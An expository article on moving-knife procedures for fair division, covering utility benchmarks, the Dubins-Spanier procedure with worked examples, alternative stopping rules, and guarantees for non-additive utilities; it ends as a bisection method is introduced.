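# Moving-knife procedures for fair division and the shares they guarantee

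## What is being divided and what it means to secure a share

A moving-knife procedure is a method for dividing a resource among several people who have equal claims to it. A knife sweeps slowly across the resource, and each person can stop it and take the part it has passed. The method belongs to fair division, a field in which mathematicians, economists and computer scientists study how people with different tastes can divide things without a judge who knows those tastes. Someone who knows only her own preferences can work out in advance when to stop the knife to guarantee herself a minimum share. That minimum depends on how she values the resource and its parts.

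### The manna and its shares

Economists call the resource the *manna* and the n people who divide it the *agents*. The manna may be a cake that is half vanilla and half chocolate, a bundle of goods such as a sack of flour and a tub of butter, or a list of chores that must be done, such as six hours of cleaning and four of bookkeeping. Agents want more of a good manna (the cake, the bundle) and less of a bad one (the chores). Some mannas are mixed, as when business partners who part ways must divide the firm's debts along with its assets. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2022) models all these cases and lets agents disagree about which parts are good.

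A *share* is the part of the manna that one agent receives. It may be empty or consist of several separate pieces. A *partition* splits the manna into n shares, with no overlap and nothing left over. For a bundle of two goods, a share is a pair of amounts (x, y). If there is one unit of each good, two agents divide the bundle by giving (x, y) to one and (1 − x, 1 − y) to the other. One can picture a bundle as a cake with a flour region and a butter region, where an agent cares only about how much she gets from each region.

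Each agent has a *utility function* u, which assigns a number to every share, with zero for the empty one. Chores get negative numbers. An agent's numbers describe only that agent's tastes, and the theory never requires comparing Ann's 60 with Bob's 60.

The manna must also be *non-atomic*, meaning that it contains no indivisible part that matters to any agent. Gale (1993) writes that the cake must not be "too lumpy", because if everyone has their heart set on the cherry in the middle, the case is hopeless unless they can split the cherry. Suppose two agents both value the cherry at 60 and the rest of the cake at 40. Whoever doesn't get the cherry gets at most 40, so no method can guarantee both agents half the value. When a moving knife crosses the cherry, the value of the slice behind it jumps, perhaps from 20 to 80, so neither agent can stop the knife when the slice is worth 50.

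The formal condition is continuity. The distance between two shares is the size of the part that lies in only one of them. On a loaf one metre long, the slice from 0 to 0.5 and the slice from 0.1 to 0.6 are 0.2 apart. Bogomolnaia and Moulin require the difference in utility between two shares to shrink to zero as the distance between them does. The value of the slice behind a moving knife then changes without jumps, so if it starts at 0 and ends at 100, it must pass through 50.

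A moving knife can fail even when no single point of the cake has any value. Hill and Morrison (2008), in *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division*, describe a cake whose whole value lies in an infinitely thin layer of frosting on top. No point of the frosting has any value by itself, but a horizontal knife moving down from the top passes all the value in the first instant, so every agent calls "stop" at once. A knife held at another angle would work. The continuity condition rules this case out by requiring that a layer with no volume have no value, and it ensures that the knife works at every angle.

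### Additive and monotone utility

Most of the literature on cake-cutting assumes that utility is *additive*, meaning that the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts.

- She values the vanilla half at 60 and the chocolate half at 40, spread evenly over each half.
- A share with half the vanilla and all the chocolate is worth 30 + 40 = 70 to her.

The usual model represents the cake as the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each agent a density function. Her value for a slice is the area under her density between the slice's two ends. *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* (Arndt, Im and colleagues, 2026) also uses this model.

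Many preferences are not additive in this way. A weaker assumption is that utility is *monotone*, meaning that a larger share is never worse when the manna is good and never better when it is bad. For example, a baker who needs flour and butter in equal amounts has utility min{x, y}, the smaller of her quantities x of flour and y of butter.

- Flour alone is worth min{1, 0} = 0 to her, and butter alone is worth min{0, 1} = 0.
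- Both together are worth min{1, 1} = 1, although the two parts were worth 0 + 0.

Chores are similar for someone who tires. If h hours of cleaning have utility −h², two hours have utility −4 and four hours have utility −16, twice the total of −8 for two separate two-hour stints. Additive utility is monotone unless the agent likes some parts of the manna and dislikes others, such as the icing and the raisins in a cake.

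### A guarantee is a worst case

A division rule *guarantees* an agent γ if she has a strategy that brings her a share worth at least γ, whatever the other agents want and whatever they do. Once the manna and the rule are fixed, the highest number she can secure depends only on her utility function u and the number of agents n, so Bogomolnaia and Moulin write it Γ(u; n). Two agents with the same utility function therefore have the same guarantee. For every combination of n utility functions, there must also be a partition that gives each agent at least her own Γ. In *Tight Guarantees in the Commons*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024) call a worst-case entitlement of this kind arguably the most important idea in fair division.

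A guarantee is usually less than what an agent ends up with, and less than what she could get by exploiting what she knows about the others. For example, in *divide and choose*, the oldest division rule, one agent cuts the cake in two and the other picks a piece. Stanford's *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, a set of lecture slides, describes a cutter who values each bit of the left half of the cake twice as much as each bit of the right half, so the left half is worth 2/3 of the cake to her. If she knows nothing about the chooser, she should cut 3/8 of the way from the left end, because both pieces are then worth exactly 1/2 to her and she gets that much whichever one he takes.

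Now suppose she knows that the chooser values the cake evenly along its length. She can cut at 0.49. He takes the right-hand piece, which is slightly longer, and she keeps a piece worth about 0.65 to her. In equilibrium, where each agent does the best she can given what the other is doing, she would cut at the midpoint and get 2/3. But if she is wrong about him and he likes the left end too, he takes the left-hand piece and she is left with about 0.35. Her guarantee is 1/2, the most she can be sure of without knowing anything about him. How much weight an agent should put on this guarantee depends on how much she dislikes risk and how little she knows about the others.

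A guarantee is the least an agent can receive, not the average. Hill (2008), in *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting*, considers a lottery in which each of n agents wins the entire cake with probability 1/n. Each agent's expected share is worth 1/n of the cake, but all except one receive nothing, so the lottery guarantees each agent zero.

### Four benchmarks

To judge whether a guarantee is generous one needs something to compare it with, and the literature uses four yardsticks.

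With n agents, an agent's *proportional share* is 1/n of their own value for the whole manna. It suits additive utility. If three agents divide a cake that Ann values at 100, her proportional share is about 33.3.

An agent's *equal-split utility* is her utility for a bundle that contains 1/n of every good. Utilities need not be additive for this definition, but the manna must consist of goods that can be measured out.

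The *Maxmin utility* is what she would get if she could choose the partition but had to take the worst share in it. She looks for the partition whose worst share is as good as possible:

Maxmin(u; n) = the maximum, over all partitions into n shares, of the lowest utility in the partition.

The *minMax utility* reverses the roles. Somebody else picks the partition, as unkindly as possible, and she has first choice from it:

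minMax(u; n) = the minimum, over all partitions into n shares, of the highest utility in the partition.

The baker, whose utility is min{x, y}, divides one unit of flour and one unit of butter with one other agent. Her equal-split utility is min{1/2, 1/2} = 1/2. For the other two benchmarks she has to compare partitions, and a few are enough to show the pattern.

| The two shares (flour, butter) | Her utility for each | Better share | Worse share |
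|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.7, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.8) | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her Maxmin, the highest number that can appear in the last column, is 1/2. Her utility for a share never exceeds the flour in it, and the two shares contain one unit of flour in total, so at least one is worth 1/2 or less. An equal split makes both worth 1/2. Her minMax, the lowest number that can appear in the column for the better share, is 0, which she gets when one share has all the flour and the other has all the butter. In divide and choose, she can secure her Maxmin as the cutter by making two equal bundles, but only her minMax as the chooser, because the cutter may separate the flour from the butter.

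In the first and last rows of the table, both shares are worth the same to her. Such a partition is called an *equipartition*. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that when utility is monotone, the Maxmin is the value of the agent's best equipartition and the minMax is the value of her worst. This is because she can take any uneven partition and move small amounts from the better shares to the worst one until all are equal in value, which raises the lowest value and reduces the highest.

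With additive utility, maxmin, minMax and the proportional share are the same number. The values of the n shares in any partition add up to the value of the whole cake, so the best share is worth at least 1/n of it and the worst at most 1/n. A non-atomic cake always has an equipartition, in which every share is worth exactly 1/n, so both bounds are attained. Because the three values are equal, writers on additive cakes seldom need more than one benchmark.

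This depends on divisibility, as the cake with the cherry shows. If an agent values the indivisible cherry at 60 and the rest of the cake at 40, the most even division into two shares puts the cherry in one and everything else in the other. Her Maxmin is then 40 and her minMax 60, the reverse of their usual order, with the proportional share of 50 in between. No procedure can guarantee 60 to each of two such agents, because only one can receive the cherry.

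When utilities are not additive, the proportional share is a poor benchmark because it depends on the scale of the numbers. Squaring the baker's utility does not change how she ranks shares. Half the value of the whole is still 1/2, but an equal split is now worth only 1/4 to her, and two such bakers could not both reach 1/2. The other three benchmarks avoid this problem because each is the utility of some actual share.

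Maxmin is an upper bound on any guarantee offered to all agents alike, because all the agents might have the same tastes. It is not always possible to give every agent their Maxmin. Suppose the baker shares with Bob, who uses only whichever of the two goods he has more of, so his utility is max{x, y}. Bob's Maxmin is 1, from a partition with one good in each share. The baker gets her own Maxmin of 1/2 only if she takes at least half of each good, which leaves Bob with at most 1/2.

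### Where the procedure came from

Divide and choose is ancient, but it works only for two people. In the 1940s the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus extended it to three. According to Macmillan's *Cake-Division Procedures*, a textbook chapter, he could not extend it to four and put the problem to his colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster, who solved it for any number of people. In their *last-diminisher* method, the agents take turns trimming a slice, and the last one to trim it keeps it. Steinhaus reported the method in 1948.

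The moving knife dates from 1961, when Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier described a knife passing steadily over the cake in place of the rounds of trimming. Writers often credit the procedure to them, but Hill objects that Dubins and Spanier themselves presented it as "in essence" the solution of Banach and Knaster. It is probably fairest to call it a continuous version of the earlier method.

For decades, moving-knife procedures were used only for cakes with additive utility, where they secure each agent her proportional share. Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin extended the analysis to monotone utility. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (2023) proves that the knife then secures every agent a utility between her minMax and her Maxmin. It is still largely unknown which guarantees are the best possible in that setting.

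## Running the one-knife procedure when values add up

When utility is additive, one moving knife is enough to guarantee every agent her proportional share of 1/n. No rule can guarantee every agent more than that.

Dubins and Spanier described a procedure in 1961 with a few rules, which a referee enforces. Its guarantee comes from a strategy that each agent is free to follow or ignore. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, distinguishes the rules from the strategy. The distinction is useful here because an agent who ignores the strategy may lose her own guarantee but cannot spoil anyone else's.

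### Instructions for the referee and for the agents

The referee needs to know nothing about anybody's tastes.

1. Hold the knife over the left end of the cake and move it slowly to the right. Any agent still taking part may call "stop" at any time.
2. When an agent calls, cut the cake at the knife. She takes the piece between the previous cut and the knife (in the first round, between the left end and the knife) and leaves.
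3. If several agents call at the same instant, give the piece to any one of them. The others stay in.
4. Start the next round from the cut. When only one agent remains, she takes the rest.

With n agents this takes n − 1 cuts, the fewest that can produce n pieces, and everyone gets a single unbroken slice.

An agent has a short calculation to do before each round. She counts the agents still taking part, including herself, and calls that number m. She works out her value R for the cake that remains. Her *stopping point* is the position x at which the piece behind the knife is worth R/m to her. If her density is f and the last cut was at c, she solves

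∫ f from c to x = (1/m) × ∫ f from c to 1.

She then calls when the knife gets to x, unless someone else has called first. In the first round m = n and R is her value for the whole cake, so she stops the knife at her proportional share. The last agent has nothing to calculate. (An agent whose values do not add up needs a different way to find her stopping points.)

The equation can have several solutions if a stretch of the cake is worthless to her, but they all give her the same guarantee. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2019) uses the leftmost solution, which leaves the worthless stretch to agents who may want it.

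The cake can have any shape. Hill points out that the knife need not be straight or stay parallel to itself, and that the cake may have a hole in it or be in separate pieces. The procedure only requires values to be additive and never negative, and to change continuously as the knife moves. *Dividing a Graphical Cake* (2019) describes this as projecting an object of any shape onto a line. A piece that is unbroken on the line may then be disconnected in the object. If a straight knife sweeps across a ring road from west to east, the agent who stops it second may get one stretch on the north side and another on the south. The referee can avoid this by cutting the ring at one point and treating it as a straight road.

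Endriss raises the more practical difficulty that nobody can react to a moving knife at the exact instant the strategy requires. Moving the knife slowly keeps the error small, and agents who name their stopping points in advance don't need a knife.

### Why the strategy secures 1/n

The proof is by induction on the number of agents who remain. The claim is a little more general than the guarantee itself: *if m agents remain and an agent values the remaining cake at R, the strategy brings her at least R/m, whatever the others do.*

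If m = 1, she takes everything that remains, which is worth R.

Suppose the claim holds for m − 1 agents, and consider a round with m agents. Either she gets the piece in this round or another agent does.

- If she gets it, she has stopped the knife at her stopping point, so her piece is worth exactly R/m.
- If somebody else gets it, the cut is at or before her stopping point. The piece is worth at most R/m to her, so the rest is worth at least R − R/m = (m − 1)R/m. There are now m − 1 agents, and by assumption she ends up with at least 1/(m − 1) of the rest, which is at least R/m.

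One of these must happen, because the knife will reach her stopping point if nobody else calls. Setting m = n and R = 1 gives her 1/n of the cake.

The argument uses each assumption about utility. Continuity ensures that she has a stopping point. Because no part of the cake has negative value, a piece that ends before her stopping point is worth at most R/m to her. By additivity, the rest is worth R minus the value of the lost piece.

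Every agent still gets her proportional share however the referee breaks ties, as Brânzei and Miltersen (2013) also observe in *Equilibrium Analysis in Cake Cutting*. If several agents call at the same instant, each one who loses the tie values the piece given away at exactly R/m, so the second case covers her.

The proof makes no assumption about what the other agents want or whether they are sensible. Suppose Ann values the cake evenly along its length, and two others conspire to leave her as little as possible. The first calls at 0.30, just before Ann's stopping point of 1/3. The remaining cake is worth 0.70 to Ann, so her next stopping point is at 0.65. The second calls at 0.64, and Ann takes the rest, which is worth 0.36. They can bring her share closer to 1/3 by calling closer to her stopping points, but they can't bring it below 1/3. If they call earlier, she gets more, and if both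 call as soon as the knife starts to move, she gets almost the whole cake.

*Proportional and Envy Free Moving Knife Divisions*, a set of notes from the University of Maryland, also explains why Ann should call exactly at 1/3. If she calls earlier in the first round, she gets less than 1/3. If she plans to wait until 0.40, someone else may call at 0.39. She must then share the rest, which she values at 0.61, with the third agent, and she can be sure of at most 0.305.

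### Ann, Bob and Cara

Three agents with different tastes divide the cake [0, 1]. Ann's density is 1, so she cares only about length. Bob's is 2x, so he prefers the right end. Cara's is 2(1 − x), so she prefers the left end. Each values the whole cake at 1. Their values for a slice from a to b are:

- Ann: b − a
- Bob: b² − a²
- Cara: (1 − a)² − (1 − b)²

In the first round, each of them looks for the point x where the slice from 0 to x is worth 1/3. For Ann this is x = 1/3. Bob needs x² = 1/3, so his stopping point is about 0.577. Cara needs 1 − (1 − x)² = 1/3, which gives 1 − x = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, so her stopping point is about 0.184. The knife reaches Cara's point first. She calls and leaves with the slice from 0 to about 0.184, which is worth exactly 1/3 to her.

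Ann and Bob start again from 0.184, and each now wants half of what remains. The remainder is worth 0.816 to Ann and half of it is worth 0.408, so she would stop the knife at 0.184 + 0.408 = 0.592. Cara's piece is worth only 0.184² ≈ 0.034 to Bob, so he values the remainder at 0.966 and half of it at 0.483. He would stop the knife when x² = 0.034 + 0.483 = 0.517, at x ≈ 0.719. Ann therefore calls first and gets a piece worth 0.408 to her. Bob takes the rest, which is worth 1 − 0.592² ≈ 0.650 to him.

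The rows below show how much each agent values all three pieces.

| | Cara's piece, 0 to 0.184 | Ann's piece, 0.184 to 0.592 | Bob's piece, 0.592 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Ann | 0.184 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Bob | 0.034 | 0.316 | 0.650 |

Everyone gets at least 1/3, as proved. Ann and Bob get more because they valued the pieces taken before theirs at less than 1/3 each. An agent's secured value rises whenever someone else takes a piece that the agent values at less than an equal share of the remaining cake, and it never falls. Ann's rose from 0.333 to 0.408 when Cara left. Bob's rose from 0.333 to 0.483 at the same time, then to 0.650 when Ann left.

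### Why an agent who leaves early may envy others

Cara values her own piece at 1/3 and Ann's at 1/2, so the division is not *envy-free*, which would require that no agent prefer another's piece to her own. It is still *proportional*, since each agent has her proportional share.

Endriss traces the problem to the agents getting their pieces one at a time, because an agent who has taken hers has no further influence on the cuts. When Cara left, she valued the rest of the cake at 2/3, so she would have envied neither Ann nor Bob if they had divided it into two pieces that she valued equally. But the second cut depended only on Ann's and Bob's valuations, and Ann's piece included most of what Cara liked. If Ann had shared Bob's taste for the right end, the second cut would have been at 0.719, and Cara would have valued the middle piece at 0.588.

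A trade can't repair this. Cara would gladly swap with Ann, but Ann values Cara's piece at 0.184 and her own at 0.408.

An agent who follows the strategy never envies someone who left before her, because the earlier piece was worth at most R/m to her when it was taken and she ends up with at least R/m. Agents can therefore envy only those who leave after them. Brams, Jones and Klamler (2010), in *Divide-and-conquer*, count how many cases of envy there can be. The first agent to leave may envy up to n − 2 of the others. She can't envy all n − 1, because their pieces are worth (n − 1)/n to her in total and so can't all be worth more than 1/n. The second to leave may envy up to n − 3, and so on down to the last two agents, who envy nobody. The total is at most (n − 1)(n − 2)/2, which is one case with three agents (Cara's) and 36 with ten.

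Who bears the risk depends partly on which end the knife starts from. Bob's and Cara's tastes are mirror images, so if the referee had started at the right end, Bob would have left first with 1/3 and envied Ann, while Cara would have stayed to the end and got 0.650. The choice of end doesn't affect the guarantee, but the agents may well care about it, so a referee who wants to be impartial could toss a coin.

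Some evidence suggests that this kind of envy is common and that people mind it. In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) had 131 people divide cakes with computer players that followed the recommended strategies. The procedures that guarantee only proportional shares, including a version of Dubins and Spanier's without a physical knife, produced envy in more than half of cases, and fewer than half of the participants considered them fair. Procedures designed to prevent envy produced it in 7% to 28% of cases, and over 80% of participants considered them fair. However, the participants often departed from the recommended strategies, which probably caused some of the envy.

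### Three rules for the later rounds

Writers agree on the first stopping point but not on the later ones. Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) set out three versions in *It's Not All Black and White*.

- Under the *original-share rule*, an agent always stops the knife when the piece behind it is worth 1/n of the whole cake to her.
- Under the *equal-fraction rule*, which Ann, Bob and Cara used, she stops it at 1/m of her value for what remains.
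- Under the *fixed-position rule*, she divides the whole cake into n slices of equal value before the knife starts. She stops at the end of her first slice in the first round, at the end of her second slice in the second round, and so on, wherever the earlier cuts were.

It is unclear which of these rules should be named after Dubins and Spanier. Hartman and colleagues use the name for the original-share rule, while Brânzei and Miltersen, like Brams and colleagues, use it for the equal-fraction rule. The passage Hill quotes from the 1961 paper doesn't settle the question, because it gives the slice to the "first person to indicate satisfaction" without specifying what should satisfy her.

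All three rules guarantee 1/n from the start. The proof for the original-share rule is similar to the one above. While an agent stays in, every piece removed is worth at most 1/n to her, so when m agents remain she still values the rest at m/n or more. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) devised the fixed-position rule and prove its guarantee in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms*. In Ann's case the fixed positions are 1/3 and 2/3. The first cut can't be to the right of 1/3, because she would have stopped the knife there. If she stops it at 2/3 in the second round, her piece contains the slice from 1/3 to 2/3. If Bob stops it before then, hers contains the slice from 2/3 to 1.

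The rules change after the first piece is taken. Cara has left with the slice from 0 to 0.184, and Ann must choose a stopping point x for the second round without knowing what Bob will do. If she calls first, she gets x − 0.184. If Bob calls first, she gets the rest of the cake, which is worth at least 1 − x. She is guaranteed only the smaller of these two amounts.

| Rule | Ann's stopping point | Her piece if she calls first | The least she gets if Bob calls first | What she secures |
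|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original share | 0.517 | 0.333 | 0.483 | 0.333 |
| Equal fraction | 0.592 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Fixed position | 0.667 | 0.483 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Moving x to the right raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they are equal, at 0.592, the midpoint of what remains. If Ann calls at 0.517, she gets 1/3, although she could have been sure of more. If she waits until 0.667, Bob can call just before her and leave her with hardly more than 1/3. In both cases she gives up the benefit of Cara taking a piece that was worth only 0.184 to her.

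No other plan can guarantee her more than 0.408. If Bob values the cake exactly as she does and follows the equal-fraction rule himself, he is sure of 0.408, half of what remains, which leaves her at most the other half.

Ortega and Segal-Halevi prove the same for any number of agents: in every round, the equal-fraction rule secures 1/m of what remains, and no departure from it secures more. In their example, one of five agents values the cake evenly. She would first stop the knife at 0.2, but someone else calls at 0.1. Under the original-share rule, she would next stop it at 0.3 and get 0.2. Under the equal-fraction rule, she stops it at 0.325, a quarter of the way through the remaining 0.9, and secures 0.225. The gap widens if the next two agents also leave with slices of length 0.1, so that she and one other agent share the remaining 0.7. She is then sure of 0.35 under the equal-fraction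 rule, compared with 0.2 under the original-share rule.

A better guarantee does not always mean a better result. If Ann and Bob had both used fixed positions, Bob's second position would have been at √(2/3) ≈ 0.816. Ann would have called first, at 0.667, and received 0.483 instead of 0.408. She would have received more because Bob favoured the right end, which she could not have known. If he had called at 0.66, she would have received 0.34.

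The choice of rule also affects envy. The count by Brams and colleagues holds for the equal-fraction rule but can fail for the other two. With original shares, Ann would have received 0.333 and envied Bob, whose piece she would have valued at 0.483. Cara would still have envied Ann, making two cases of envy among three agents. With fixed positions, an agent can envy someone who left before her. For example, if Bob called at 0.66, he would take a piece worth 0.476 to Ann and leave her with 0.34.

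The other two rules still have advantages. The original-share rule is the simplest to follow, because an agent looks for the same value in every round. The fixed-position rule lets her mark all her stopping points before the knife moves. Bu and colleagues proposed it partly for mechanisms in which each agent reports her density to a program that works out the cuts. They wanted an agent to risk losing her proportional share if she made any false report that changed her stopping points. The program's designer chooses the rule for everyone, but with a real knife and a referee, each agent chooses her own. Ann can therefore use the equal-fraction rule and have its guarantee whichever rule Bob and Cara prefer.

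## Computing when to stop the knife when values do not add up

The proof that an additive agent can secure 1/n relies on subtracting the value of each lost piece from the value of the cake. An agent whose values do not add up cannot do this, because she can infer little about the value of the rest from the value of the lost piece. She can still use a moving knife, but she has to find her stopping points by comparing slices with one another instead of with the whole.

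### Why a fixed fraction of the total fails

Suppose a tray one metre long holds one unit of flour and one unit of butter. The flour lies evenly along the tray, and the butter gets thicker towards the right end. A knife that has moved t metres from the left end has passed t units of flour and t² units of butter. Halfway along, it has passed half the flour but only a quarter of the butter.

The baker, whose utility is min{x, y}, shares the tray with two other agents. The whole tray is worth 1 to her, so under the additive rule she would stop the knife when the slice behind it is worth 1/3. This happens at t = √(1/3) ≈ 0.577, when the knife has passed a third of the butter. If another agent calls just before that, only 0.423 units of flour remain. If she then holds out for 1/3 again, her next stopping point is about 0.911, and the other remaining agent can call just before it and leave her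 with 0.089. If she instead settles for half of the remaining flour, she is guaranteed 0.211. An earlier first stopping point would have guaranteed her 0.25.

Under the same rule, Bob, whose utility is max{x, y}, would stop the knife too early. He would stop it at t = 1/3, where the slice contains a third of the flour, and get 1/3, although he could have secured 0.414.

Like the proportional share, the rule depends on the scale used to measure utility. If the baker squares her utility, her first stopping point moves from 0.577 to about 0.760, although her tastes haven't changed.

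No rule can guarantee every monotone agent even a fixed fraction of her proportional share. In *Mind the Gap*, Elkind, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2020) consider n agents who value a piece by its length alone. However they divide the cake, at least one of them gets no more than 1/n of its length. If three such agents value a piece of length ℓ at ℓ¹⁰, at least one gets at most 1/59,049 of the value of the whole. Steeper functions can make this fraction arbitrarily small.

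### The value of a slice along the knife path

The *knife path* is the family of shares K(t) that the knife has passed at time t. The share starts as nothing, K(0) = ∅, and grows without jumps until it is the whole manna, K(1). Bogomolnaia and Moulin give the example of a ball that expands from a fixed centre until it contains everything. A path can also run through bundles of goods, as on the tray, where K(t) is the bundle (t, t²). The referee must announce the path before the knife moves because the agents need it for their calculations.

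If one agent stops the knife at time s and the next at time t, the second agent receives K(t) without K(s). An agent's utility for this slice is

u(s, t) = u(K(t) \ K(s)).

On the tray, the slice contains t − s units of flour and t² − s² units of butter, so u(s, t) is the smaller of the two amounts for the baker and the larger for Bob. Since t² − s² = (t − s)(t + s), a slice has more flour than butter when s + t is below 1 and more butter when s + t is above 1.

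The theory needs only three facts about u(s, t). An empty slice is worth 0. A slice that starts earlier or ends later is never worse, because utility is monotone. The value changes continuously as either end moves, because both the utility and the path are continuous. The agent never has to add the values of two slices, since she will receive only one.

### The best worst slice

Imagine that an agent marks n − 1 cuts on the path before the knife starts, which gives her n planned slices. Her plan is only as good as its worst slice. Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that the knife secures her the value of the best such plan:

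Γ(u; n) is the maximum, over all sequences 0 = t₀ ≤ t₁ ≤ … ≤ tₙ = 1, of the lowest of the n values u(t₀, t₁), u(t₁, t₂), …, u(tₙ₋₁, tₙ).

This is like the Maxmin utility, except that the agent can choose only among slices of the path, not among all partitions of the manna.

To find the maximum, she looks for a plan in which all n slices have the same value. Such a plan always exists, and that value is always Γ.

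Two agents need only one cut. As it moves from 0 to 1, the value of the first slice rises from 0 and the value of the second falls to 0, so the two values are equal at some point.

With three agents, we hold the first cut at t₁ and slide the second from t₁ to 1. By the same reasoning, the second and third slices are equally good at some position of the second cut, with common value g(t₁). As t₁ moves from 0 to 1, the value of the first slice rises from 0, while g(t₁) falls to 0 because less of the path remains for the other two slices. Where these values meet, all three slices are equally good. Each further agent adds one more cut and one more such step.

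No other plan has a better worst slice. The shortest proof adapts an argument that Elkind and colleagues use for cakes whose pieces must have gaps between them. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the ends of n equally good slices, and let z₁, …, zₙ be the ends of the slices in any other plan. Let k be the first index for which zₖ is at or before tₖ, which exists because both plans end at 1. The other plan's previous cut is at or after tₖ₋₁, so its kth slice lies inside the kth equal slice and is worth no more than the common value. Swapping the two plans in this argument shows that the other plan also has a slice worth at least the common value.

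It follows that all equipartitions along one path have the same value, because the path fixes the order in which the knife passes each part of the manna. Without a fixed path, their values can differ. With two agents, for example, the baker had equipartitions worth 1/2 and 0 to her. The n equal slices along a path form an equipartition of the manna, so Γ lies between the agent's minMax and her Maxmin.

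Requiring the slices to be equally good also removes the problem of scale. If the baker squares her utility, equally good slices remain equally good, so her stopping points don't change. The speed of the knife doesn't matter either, because it changes when each slice ends but not what the slice contains.

### The baker's and Bob's stopping points

For the baker, the first slice on the tray is worth t₁², the butter in it. If t₁ is at least 1/2, the later slices contain more butter than flour, so each is worth the flour in it. Calling the common value γ, she needs t₁ = √γ for the first slice and two later slices of length γ:

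√γ + 2γ = 1, so √γ = 1/2 and γ = 1/4.

Her stopping points are 1/2 and 3/4.

For Bob, the first slice is worth t₁, the flour in it, so t₁ = γ. He values the other two slices by their butter, so t₂² − γ² = γ and 1 − t₂² = γ. Adding these gives

γ² + 2γ − 1 = 0, so γ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414.

His stopping points are about 0.414 and 0.765.

| Agent | Slice | Flour | Butter | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
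| Baker | 0 to 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Baker | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.250 |
| Baker | 0.75 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| Bob | 0 to 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.172 | 0.414 |
| Bob | 0.414 to 0.765 | 0.351 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Bob | 0.765 to 1 | 0.235 | 0.414 | 0.414 |

Both agents value the whole tray at 1, but the baker's three slices add up to 0.75 and Bob's to 1.243. An equal third of each good would be worth 1/3 to either of them, so this path is worse than an equal split for the baker and better for Bob. The baker loses because she needs the goods in equal amounts, and the path curves, giving her too much flour at first and too much butter later. Bob gains because he prefers lopsided bundles.

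### The stopping rule and its proof

Once an agent has her n − 1 stopping points, she follows Bogomolnaia and Moulin's rule and stops the knife at tₖ if exactly k − 1 others have already left with their slices. The baker stops it at 0.5 if nobody has left and at 0.75 if one agent has. With additive utility, tₖ is where the knife has passed k/n of the agent's total value, so this is the fixed-position rule.

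To see that the rule secures Γ, suppose an agent follows it while the others do whatever they like. When k − 1 others have left, the last cut must be at or before tₖ₋₁. This is true at the start, when k = 1 and the cut is at 0. After that, anyone who takes a slice before she does must have called at or before her stopping point for that round, since she would have called there herself. This includes anyone who called at the same instant and won the tie.

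- If she gets a slice by stopping the knife at tₖ, her slice starts at or before tₖ₋₁ and ends at tₖ. It contains her kth planned slice, so it is worth at least Γ.
- If she never gets to stop the knife, n − 1 others have left and the last cut is at or before tₙ₋₁. She takes everything after that cut, which contains her last planned slice and is again worth at least Γ.

For example, if two others leave at 0.49 and 0.74, the baker takes the rest of the tray. Her share contains 0.26 units of flour and about 0.45 of butter, and its value to her is 0.26.

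This proof relies on containment instead of the subtraction used in the additive proof. An agent does not have to value the pieces that others take, as long as each piece damages only one of her planned slices and leaves the later ones whole. Elkind, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Graphical Cake Cutting via Maximin Share*, extend the idea to road networks without loops, where each agent must receive a connected stretch. A branching network has no left end at which a knife could start, so they prove that some agent's plan always contains a stretch that overlaps at most one stretch in each of the other plans. Giving her that stretch leaves the others enough of their own plans to continue. On a straight road, the stretch that ends first has this property, so the agent with the earliest stopping point goes first. Their result requires that no two agents share a junction. If agents can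 share one, even three agents on a star-shaped network may be unable to divide it so that each gets the best she could guarantee herself by planning.

Containment helps only if a larger slice is never worse. *Fair Division Beyond Monotone Valuations with Applications to Equitable Graph Partitioning* (2025) points out that a utility can lose this property when the agent has to pay for what she receives. Suppose a tenant values a strip of land of length ℓ at √ℓ and pays a rent of ℓ for it. Each third of a one-kilometre field is worth about 0.244 to her after rent. If the other two agents both call as soon as the knife starts, she gets nearly the whole field, and her net utility is close to 0.

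### Why no strategy secures more

Bogomolnaia and Moulin write that it is "easy to check" that no agent can secure more than Γ with a given path, and they omit the proof. It needs only one bad case, in which all n − 1 opponents use the agent's own stopping points, calling at tₖ whenever k − 1 agents have left, and win every tie.

Until she takes a slice, the opponents leave at exactly t₁, t₂ and so on. If she takes a slice in round k, it starts at tₖ₋₁, and she must have called before tₖ because she would have lost a tie there. Her slice then lies inside her kth planned slice and is worth at most Γ. If she never takes one, the opponents leave with the first n − 1 planned slices and she receives the last, which is worth exactly Γ. No choice of stopping times brings her more. (The assumption about ties only simplifies the argument. If she won a tie at tₖ, she would get the whole kth slice,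 which is also worth Γ.)

The opponents behave this way if they happen to share her tastes and follow the rule themselves, even if they mean her no harm and know nothing about her. When three bakers divide the tray, two of them may plan to stop the knife at 0.5 and 0.75. The third can stop it at 0.49 and get 0.24, or follow the same plan and get 0.25.

The limit applies to one path and to a rule under which the stopper takes the slice behind the knife. With another path, or a rule that lets her choose her share, she may be able to secure more.

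### Finding the stopping points by bisection

Few utility functions lead to equations as simple as the baker's. In general, an agent can find her stopping points by guessing the guarantee and testing the guess.

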